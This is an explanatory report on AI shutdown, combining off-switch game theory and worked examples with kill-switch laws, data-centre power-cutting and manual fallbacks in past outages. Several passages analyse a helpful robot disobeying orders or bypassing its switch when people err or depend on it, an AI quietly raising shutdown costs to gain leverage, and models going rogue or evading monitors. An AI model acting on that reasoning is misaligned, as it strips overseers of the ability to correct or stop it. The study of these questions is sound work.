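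A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to wait for a person's decision. If it also estimates that the person might make a mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch, even if it places no value on its own survival. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about what people want. They also found that a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants accepts correction more readily but is less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

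### Orders from people who make mistakes

The result depends on the person knowing when to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. In general, the robot should wait for the person if its uncertainty is large compared with her tendency to make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a related proof that, when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

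*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the question from one decision to a series of orders. In the paper's model, a person who knows her own preferences tells a robot which action to take, but she doesn't always choose the best one. An obedient robot does what she says, while a second robot infers what she wants from all her orders and takes the action that seems best.

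If a person ever makes mistakes, a robot that infers what she wants from her orders can serve her better than one that always obeys, but it must sometimes disobey her to do so. As it learns more about what she wants, it obeys her less, until it follows an order only when the order is the best choice. Its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually largest with people who make the most mistakes, though it takes longer to learn what they want.

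As tasks become more complex and people who have handed over decisions get out of practice, their orders become less reliable. A machine that aimed to help them, and correctly detected this decline, would have good reason to give their orders less weight. People could then lose effective control of the machine even though it had no selfish aims.

That conclusion assumes that the machine has an accurate model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues also tested robots that ignored some of the person's concerns. Such a robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant concerns was more obedient and still did well.

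Milli and colleagues suggested a check for the dangerous case, in which the robot's model of the person is wrong. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and calculates how often it would have followed a first order if it had been free to choose. If it would have done so much less than always, its model is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. They wanted robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but thought designers should lean towards obedience in the meantime. This caution is sensible as long as nobody can reliably tell from outside whether a machine's model has left something out.

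### A switch that costs something to use

The off-switch game and Aghion and Tirole's model of bosses and subordinates both assume that doing nothing causes no loss. That assumption is reasonable for a machine that books hotels, but not for one that people depend on. An example invented for this report shows how losses from a shutdown change the value of the off switch.

Suppose a machine's plan yields +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If nobody can stop it, the plan is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Now suppose a person can switch the machine off without loss and always knows whether the plan is good. She lets the good plans run and stops the bad ones, which raises the average to 7, so the switch is worth 7 − 4 = 3.

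Now suppose that stopping the machine does harm K. She still stops every bad plan, but each stop now does that harm, so the switch is worth 3 − 0.3K. That is 1.8 if K is 4, and 0.6 if K is 8. If K is 10, the switch still works and she still has every right to use it, but it is worth nothing because stopping a bad plan does as much harm as letting it run.

Mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose stopping is free but she makes the wrong choice with probability e, stopping good plans as often as she lets bad ones through. The average is then 7 − 10e. If she is wrong 30 percent of the time, it falls to 4, and she might as well not have a switch. With both problems together, the switch is worth

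3 − 10e − 0.3K − 0.4Ke.

The last term accounts for mistaken shutdowns, which waste both K and a good plan. If K is 4 and e is 0.1, the switch is worth 0.64.

| Cost of stopping (K) | Never wrong | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| 8 | 0.6 | −0.72 | −2.04 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.4 | −2.8 |

Where the number is negative, people would get better results by never using the switch. Dependence raises K, the loss from stopping the machine, and complexity raises e, how often a person is wrong, and each makes the other worse. If stopping causes no loss, a person can be wrong up to 30 percent of the time before the switch becomes useless. That limit falls to about 16 percent when K is 4 and below 5 percent when K is 8, and few people judge complex decisions that accurately.

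Wherever the number is negative, a robot that wanted only the best for people would have a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result that a robot gains by letting people decide therefore becomes less reliable as people come to depend on the robot.

The size of the possible harm also matters. A person who knew that a plan would do 100 units of damage should stop it even if K were 50. Dependence gives people a reason not to stop a machine only when the harm is smaller than K, so people who have to tolerate small harms may still be able to prevent a disaster if they recognise it in time.

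### What the model omits

In the simple game, the person knows everything relevant, but people often hand over decisions to a machine because it knows more than they do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies players who each know only some of the relevant facts. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows which version the deletion program was written for.

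| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, a person with the old version will refuse, because running an unknown program would be worth −1 to her on average, while a person with the new version will agree. The overall average is then 1. The assistant can do better by running programs for the old version without asking and asking only about the others. The person can then infer from being asked which kind of program it has, and the average rises to 1.75. So even a helpful machine and a perfectly rational person can do best if the machine sometimes acts without asking her.

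Garber and colleagues also proved that a machine never needs to defer to a person if it knows everything she knows. Step 2 leads towards that extreme, although on most questions people still know something about their own wishes that a machine has to learn from them. Giving the person more information doesn't reliably help, because in some of the researchers' examples it makes the machine defer less.

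Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a person who has a working switch but would let a harmful plan go ahead. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the plan is safe and worth 430, and a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous and worth −840. On average it looks worth 49 to her, so she would approve it. The robot can predict this, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so it doesn't ask. The shelf comes down even though both wanted to avoid it.

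In Tong's example, the accident happens because the operator lacks a fact that only the robot has. Nothing is lost by stopping and her reasoning is sound, so neither K nor carelessness explains it. The problem disappears if she and the robot have agreed that it asks only when it has found a danger, because she then knows from the question that she should stop the plan. She would still be relying on the robot to recognise the danger and keep to the agreement.

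The basic game also ends after one decision. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider 100 rounds in which a robot can take one action worth −1 or another worth +1. If it proposes the bad action first and the person tells it to shut down, a robot designed to help has a reason to stay on and propose the good one. They solve this by letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down". They also point out that questions take up people's time. A household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be almost useless, so a robot will sometimes have to act without asking. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), another multi-step version, the machine learns when to ask and when to act alone.

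Over a long series of decisions, people get out of practice, which raises e, and build more of their work around the machine, which raises K. In the invented example, suppose that K starts at 0 and rises by 1 a year, e starts at 5 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, and the quality of the machine's plans stays the same. The switch is worth 2.5 at the start and 0.3 after five years. By the end of the sixth year, its value is negative.

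Learning can also work in people's favour. Seeing the results of each decision may make them better judges, which would lower e, and rehearsing a shutdown may lower K. The example doesn't show which effect will be stronger, because that depends on how people run the system.

Finally, the machine may influence K. Neth mentions a similar gap in the original game, which ignores the possibility that Rob's proposals change what Alice wants. Suppose a company asks an AI how to save money, and the AI correctly advises it to close an old control room that nobody has used for three years. The advice raises K, even if the AI has no interest in protecting itself. A machine that wanted to avoid shutdown could give the same advice, and the company would find it hard to tell the difference. This is the most plausible way for a machine to gain leverage, because it would not have to threaten anyone. An owner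 who wants to keep customers also has an incentive to raise K, and can do so without the machine's help.

### A machine that accepts shutdown

Much research on off switches aims to make machines accept shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines the task as designing artificial agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that this is difficult, because agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to interfere with the button. A solution would remove one of the worst dangers of advanced AI, but it would not remove K. Removing Claude from the Pentagon took seven months, although nobody reported that it resisted.

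Dependence is one of at least six things that can make a system hard to stop. A cooperative machine would help with some of them more than others.

| Why people can't easily stop it | Example | Would a machine that accepts shutdown help? |
|---|---|---|
| It acts faster than people can react | A faulty trading program cost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 | Only after people react |
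| People don't notice its growing power or the harm it does | Leaded petrol harmed children for decades before most countries banned it | Only after people notice |
| It has backups in many places | Bitcoin runs on thousands of computers | Yes, if every copy obeys |
| People depend on it | Claude at the Pentagon | No |
| Something or someone defends it | Tobacco companies fought regulation for decades | Yes, unless its defenders are people |
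| It spreads or copies itself | The Morris worm disabled thousands of computers in 1988 | Yes, if every copy obeys |

Dependence makes the other problems worse because people who expect a shutdown to do a lot of harm will wait for stronger evidence. In the invented example, suppose a person can only estimate the probability that the plan is bad. If the shutdown itself does no harm, she should stop the plan once that probability passes 50 percent. The threshold rises to 70 percent if K is 4, and to 90 percent if K is 8. Sabien expects the evidence about dangerous AI to stay ambiguous, with reasonable-sounding experts always ready to argue that one more step is safe. If he is right, people who depend heavily on a machine may never become sure enough to stop it, even if each of them weighs the evidence correctly.

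## Laws and physical means for stopping an AI system

Even an AI system that does not resist shutdown is hard to stop unless someone has the right to order the shutdown and the means to carry it out. Lawmakers in Europe and America have been trying to provide both. Their measures differ in who can shut a system down, but most make little provision for the people who depend on it.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

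The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the power to stop an AI system to the organisation that uses it. The Act's strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, such as those that help to run a water supply, choose between job applicants or send out ambulances. According to the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to decide not to use the system or to reverse its output. National regulators can also order a provider to withdraw a dangerous system.

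Article 14 of the EU AI Act does more for effective control than a switch alone would. Providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, and stay alert to automation bias, which the article names. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. But these rules don't give the organisation another way to do the work if it switches the system off. A water company could have a trained engineer with a working stop button and the authority to press it, and still have no other way to balance its pumps.

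The AI Act does not define a safe state. Software that sends out ambulances halts safely, in the engineering sense, if it finishes the order it is issuing, saves its records and sends nothing more. But patients are safe only if dispatchers can then take over the calls, and Article 14 does not require anyone to keep dispatchers practised at this. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one way a provider may make a system robust.

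These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. The regulation also removed AI in machinery from most of the high-risk rules and left it to a separate machinery law, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

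Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must eventually comply. A private company could therefore spend the next year arranging its work around a system with no stop procedure and then legally keep using it.

### California and Montana

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, the developer would have had to build the capability for a *full shutdown*, which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to state in writing when it would use this capability. State officials could not have shut a model down themselves, but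 the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

One clause of SB 1047 dealt with dependence by requiring developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. This left the assessment to developers, who may know little about who relies on their models. A developer might sell access to a software firm that builds a planning tool and sells it to a power company. The developer may never learn that the power company uses its model. The clause could also have given a reluctant developer a respectable reason to delay a shutdown.

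Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than on whether people used them in risky settings. His objection applies to dependence too, since a hospital may find it harder to stop using a cheap program that schedules its operations than an expensive chatbot. California's later law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

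Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, mainly protects computer users from the government. The state may restrict the lawful private use of computers only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Some descriptions of the Act say it also requires an off switch for AI-run infrastructure. The bill as introduced did require operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time.

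The enacted text of the Montana law is much weaker. An operator whose critical infrastructure runs wholly or partly on AI must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. The policy can include a fallback but does not have to. The operator does not have to write it until after deploying the system, although planning how to work without a machine is much easier while people are still doing so.

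### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and broken into Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with a bill. Lieu wanted the federal government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

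The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in development and earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, could order the company to do any of these.

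A covered incident includes unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also includes interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Officials would therefore need evidence of an incident, not just a suspicion that people had become too dependent on the AI. If a medical system gave slightly worse advice about thousands of patients, investigators might take years to attribute ten deaths to it.

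A company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For one with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is about 15 percent of daily revenue, so the company could make more money by paying the fine than by stopping. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might deter such a company more.

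The bill provides more for people who depend on a model than SB 1047 did. When officials write the rules, they must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of a graduated response, which could mean slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A developer can realistically provide an earlier version, which would help if the latest update introduced the fault. After considering these measures, officials could still decide not to require any of them.

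After an emergency order, the company would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. The bill sets no minimum notice, so a hospital might learn of the shutdown only when its software stopped. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request to the Secretary would not suspend the order. The bill gives the hospital no appeal of its own, even if the hospital could show that the shutdown would harm its patients more than the fault would.

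The US House of Representatives recorded the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It was still in committee in mid-September, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more House bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency develop standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act is a Republican proposal for another kill switch.

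### Britain's refusal

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The reason, given in the headline's quotation, is that a British switch would not protect Britain from superintelligent systems "created in the US".

This is a good argument against expecting one country's switch to stop a dangerous system abroad. It is less convincing for AI used in British hospitals and banks, because the government could order them to stop using a model wherever its developer was. Britain's bigger difficulty is that somebody else can turn the model off: if the US government ordered an American developer to shut one down, British users might lose it too, without having any say. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one.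 A country that imports most of its AI needs such plans whether or not it has its own switch.

### From monitoring to the power line

Most of these proposals assume that an order to stop will work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, examines what would happen if officials had to cut the electricity. It arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI on a six-rung ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the top. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows who would probably lose service at each rung.

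| Rung | Action | Who acts | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer or the firm using the model | Nobody |
| 2 | Disconnect the system from networks voluntarily and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | Users of that system |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Everyone who uses the model |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | Every customer of the data centre |
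| 5 | Force a disconnection from networks | Network companies and the data centre's operator | The same customers, perhaps with others on the same network |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Every customer of the data centre, and possibly its neighbours on the grid |

Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system in a known place, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if a system threatened civilisation. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in rented space in a data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version, so rung 3 is unavailable. The data centre's operator could still turn off the machines. If the operator refused, officials would probably have to go to court, which would take time.

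Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut power to a data centre quickly and lawfully. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written with an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site in mind. A utility can normally cut off a customer at once for a physical hazard such as dangerous wiring, but a data centre's wiring may be sound while a program running there harms people thousands of miles away.

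The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has mostly used them to keep power flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from closing old coal plants. An order of October 2026 came closer to a disconnection, because it allowed a power distributor to direct very large customers to switch to their backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

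The October order suggests that officials can take data centres off the grid quickly when electricity is short. It would not have stopped any AI, because the computers would have kept running on their own generators. No court has ruled on whether officials could use the same powers to turn the computers off.

Backup power also makes cutting grid power less useful than it looks. Many operators design their data centres to switch to local generators at the smallest sign of trouble on the grid, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance magazine. In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect at once. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that this left the grid with 1,500 megawatts of excess power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and forced emergency adjustments to prevent wider blackouts. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent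 events in which data centres lost grid power and kept running on backup power.

Officials who cut a data centre's grid connection would therefore still have to wait for its backup generators to run out of fuel or get somebody to turn them off. That person would usually work for the operator, whose refusal was the reason for cutting the power. Operators install the generators because customers can't tolerate an outage, but this protection against accidental failures also makes a deliberate shutdown harder.

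The legal gap matters less when people depend on a system than when a system has escaped. Colgan and colleagues exclude ordinary failures from their analysis because officials can order the systems' owners to act. A faulty program that a city depends on also has an owner, so nobody would need to cut its power if the owner complied. Less drastic measures could still fail for two of the reasons the paper gives: the developer may be unwilling to act, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Dependence makes both problems more likely, and a faster way to cut the power would not solve either.

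### A signal that keeps chips running

Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building the control into the chips. Under his idea, which Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, every chip in a data centre would stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Officials could then stop the chips by no longer sending the message, without having to cut the power or deal with backup generators.

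A keep-alive signal would also create a new single point of failure. If the authorities' transmitter worked 99.99 percent of the time, it would be silent for about 53 minutes a year, and any silence longer than a minute would stop every chip that needed the signal. Hospitals with contracts for three different AI models would lose all three at once if the models ran on such chips.

Chips that could run for six hours after the last message would keep working through most transmitter faults, but a dangerous system could also run for six hours after officials had decided to stop it. The interval has to be longer than a repair usually takes and shorter than the time in which the AI could do serious harm. For a fast enough system, no interval would meet both conditions. Chips already in data centres would also need to be replaced or modified. Governments would have to agree on who sends the signal,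 since few would buy chips that a rival could turn off.

### The dispute over who should hold the switch

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that an off switch for one site is "probably technically trivial" because it can mean unplugging a cable. He thinks doing this worldwide would be almost impossible, but that local action could have been enough for the incidents so far. He sees the main obstacle as companies' lack of incentive to use even a simple switch, since stopping a system disrupts their own operations and loses them business to competitors.

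Vermeer's argument is the best case for giving the government a way to switch off an AI system. A developer's managers know the system well, but they lose revenue when they stop it. Customers know what they would lose but may not have seen any danger. A public official can take account of people who are neither owners nor customers. The government has less of an advantage when it also uses the model. The Pentagon, for example, ordered Claude's removal but kept it running during a war.

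Opponents fear that officials would abuse the power. WCBM's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), a repost of a Townhall opinion piece, warns in its title that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The AI Kill Switch Act provides some protection against this by requiring the Secretary to find that an incident has occurred, consult two other senior officials, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress.

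But its definition of a loss of control is loose. AI systems often misunderstand what people want, and a determined official could describe many ordinary mistakes as the pursuit of an unintended goal. The same Secretary would also decide the first appeal. By the time a company won in court months later, its customers might already have moved to a rival. A narrower definition and a faster hearing before a judge would address much of the objection while keeping the power to shut a system down.

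Another objection is that a shutdown could do more harm than the AI. A Washington Examiner opinion piece makes the strongest version of this claim in its title, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). ChatGPT's outage in June 2025 caused no known disaster, but the claim would become more plausible if power companies and hospitals came to depend on one model, particularly if an attacker could trigger the shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the more ordinary worry that a shutdown could disrupt business operations.

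In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) object that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question but leaves much of the other two to officials' judgement. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond. He thinks of a kill switch as a set of actions that can isolate a system, reduce what it does or stop it. This approach suits systems that people depend on better than a single switch does, because people can often do without one function but not the whole system.

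According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI aims to take people out of some of these decisions through "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic stop can act before people have time to react, and concern over lost revenue does not delay it. But it can't account for a hospital's dependence on the system if nobody has entered that information. Automatic stops are therefore easier to justify for a single misbehaving agent than for a model that thousands of organisations use.

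### Authority or dependence?

The table compares what the measures provide.

| Measure | Who may order a stop | What stops | Provision for people who depend on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The organisation using the system | One high-risk system | A halt in a safe state | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer, or a court | The model and versions the developer controls | The developer considers disruption to infrastructure | Vetoed in 2024 |
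| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Nobody gains a new power | Nothing specified | A risk management policy | Enacted in 2025 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Large commercial systems | Notice, and perhaps a backup or earlier version | In committee in September 2026 |
| UK government | Nobody gains a new power | Nothing | None | Rejected a kill switch in September 2026 |

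These measures deal mostly with authority. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. But even if an order to stop a system worked perfectly, its users would still have to manage without it. None of the five measures requires a hospital or a power company to show that it could work without its AI for a day.

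Legal authority to order a shutdown is still useful. It is the obvious remedy if a developer refuses to stop a harmful model because it would lose money, and people who depend on the model only a little can bear the interruption. The order becomes less useful as people depend on the model more. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is impossible from those in which it is "extremely costly". People who depend heavily on a machine that does not resist shutdown are in the second situation, and a new legal power does not make switching it off less disruptive.

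Lawmakers know how to reduce this dependence, because they have already done so for banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function without disrupting their business. The Act puts the duty on the organisations that depend on the technology, which know best what they would lose without it. But a bank could comply by arranging to replace one AI supplier with another, as the Pentagon did, and still have nobody who could do the work without AI.

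## Designing systems that people can manage without

Governments and companies often don't ask how they would manage without a technology until it has become hard to give up. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

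Collingridge's example was the car, which Kaczynski also used. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could still have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today anyone can measure the harm, but changing cars would also mean changing the many other things that depend on them.

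Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A mistake should be quick and cheap to discover, and should do little harm before people correct it. He called the expense of correcting it the *control cost*. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they abandon it.

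Genus and Stirling list the warning signs of inflexibility that Collingridge looked for in a technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle, among other projects. The data centres that run large AI models have all four. An organisation that rents a model by the month avoids them, so the model looks cheap to drop. But most of the cost of dropping it would come from rebuilding staff, skills and procedures, which the price of the software does not include.

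He also described how planners' forecasts can fulfill themselves. Energy officials feared a shortage more than a surplus, so they built generously for the demand they forecast. Consumers used more because supply was plentiful, which made the forecast look right. A hospital could do the same with AI. Its managers expect the software to handle more patients, so they buy capacity for it. Doctors then send it more cases because the capacity is there, and the older way of working starts to look like a waste of money.

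Croy's main objection is that nobody can know early on how much to spend on flexibility, which Collingridge admitted is expensive. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, and if a technology's faults turn out to be rare or trivial, the money spent preparing for them is wasted. Croy would settle for developing some easily corrected options alongside the others.

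This is a good objection to keeping every technology flexible, but a weaker one to preparing for the loss of a machine that does a known job. A water company can measure how long the town's tanks last and how long its crews need to switch to working the pumps by hand, even though it can't predict how its software will go wrong.

### The takeover-time condition

People can manage without a system only if the takeover time is shorter than the tolerable outage. Takeover time is measured from the moment the work stops, so it includes the minutes or hours it takes to notice the failure, decide what to do and gather the staff. The fallback must also be able to do enough of the work for as long as the machine stays off.

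The condition matters most when a machine fails suddenly or has to be stopped at once. In a planned change, people can get the fallback running before they switch the machine off. But if the machine is doing harm, the harm continues for as long as they take to prepare the fallback.

In an invented example, a water company lets AI schedule the pumps at 24 stations. If the AI stops, it takes an hour to notice the fault and call out the crews. A crew then has to visit every station, and each visit takes an hour. The town's tanks hold eight hours of water on an ordinary day and six in a heatwave, and they don't start to refill until the last station is running.

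| Crews | Takeover time | Ordinary day (8 hours of water) | Heatwave (6 hours of water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 hours | 3 hours to spare | 1 hour to spare |
| 4 | 7 hours | 1 hour to spare | 1 hour too late |
| 3 | 9 hours | 1 hour too late | 3 hours too late |

The company starts with six crews. The AI works well and the crews have little to do, so the company cuts them to four and later to three. Each cut saves money, and customers notice nothing. Without the AI, the town would be at risk in a heatwave with four crews and would run dry on any day of the year with three.

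The company could also fail to meet the condition without dismissing anyone. If crews never visit the stations and slow to 90 minutes at each, four crews would take ten hours. A larger tank would help without any extra staff. With ten hours of water, three practised crews would have an hour to spare on an ordinary day, though they would still be too late in a heatwave.

### Breakers that people could close by hand

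On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training company SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats, reconstructs the attack. The attackers got into the distributors' office networks with infected documents sent by email, stole passwords and worked their way to the control systems. Then they used the distributors' own software to open circuit breakers at the substations. They also wiped computers, ruined devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so customers could not report outages.

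Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reported that everyone had power again within three to six hours. The control systems took much longer to recover, and two months later the distributors were still running their networks under restrictions.

The Ukrainians probably owed this recovery to their older equipment as well as their skill. SANS warned that companies with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on an American bill, also notes that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. The distributors had automated enough for an attacker to open their breakers remotely, but staff could still close them on site. A company that modernises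 further can easily lose this manual control, because hand-operated equipment seems redundant until an attack happens.

The American bill was meant to apply this lesson. Senator Angus King's *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks* describes it as directing the Department of Energy to examine replacing automated systems with "low-tech redundancies", such as manual procedures. Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act, but it does not require any utility to keep a manual backup. The committee's version set up a voluntary two-year pilot programme, authorised $11.5 million and gave federal agencies no new power to regulate. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, a summary of the final law, likewise describes a pilot programme and an engineering strategy.

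Governments have since asked for more, though still as advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate their vital control systems from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, launched its own version in May 2026. It asks operators to practise switching to manual systems in case isolation fails, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026). Three months is a demanding target because an isolated company might have to work by hand the whole time, whereas the Ukrainian crews had to restore the power only once.

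### An aluminium company on paper

On 19 March 2019, criminals used ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, to disable thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Hydro cut its plants off from the network, refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups. Meanwhile, workers ran many production lines by hand for weeks, using printed orders, and retired employees came back to help at some plants.

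The smelters kept running with extra manual work, which mattered because metal can freeze solid in the pots if a smelter loses power for more than a few hours. The division that shapes aluminium into parts for cars and buildings was disrupted most. It ran at about half its normal rate in the first days. A week after the attack, most of it was back to 70 or 80 percent, but the unit that makes windows and façades had almost stopped.

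Hydro estimated its losses in the first week at 300 to 350 million kroner. Later estimates of the total ranged from about 550 million to 800 million kroner, or roughly $60 million to $90 million. Even the highest figure is about half a percent of Hydro's annual revenue. A complete stop at all its plants would clearly have cost far more, though nobody can say exactly how much manual operation saved.

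Most of Hydro's customers could wait a few weeks for window frames, so a fallback that did half the work was good enough. Hydro also had help from retired workers who remembered how the plants ran before computers. That is less reassuring, because in another decade or two there will be nobody like them to call unless the company teaches the old methods to people who have never needed them.

### Why a market can halt and a hospital can't

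Knight Capital, an American trading firm, needed only to stop a program, not replace it. By 1 August 2012, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. That day's orders accidentally triggered an old program on the eighth, which kept buying and selling shares because it did not record that the orders had already been filled. Within 45 minutes, Knight had made about four million unintended trades and lost more than $400 million.

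Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm had no adequate procedure for responding to such an incident. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old program too. A quick way to stop all trading would have let them look for the fault without rushing.

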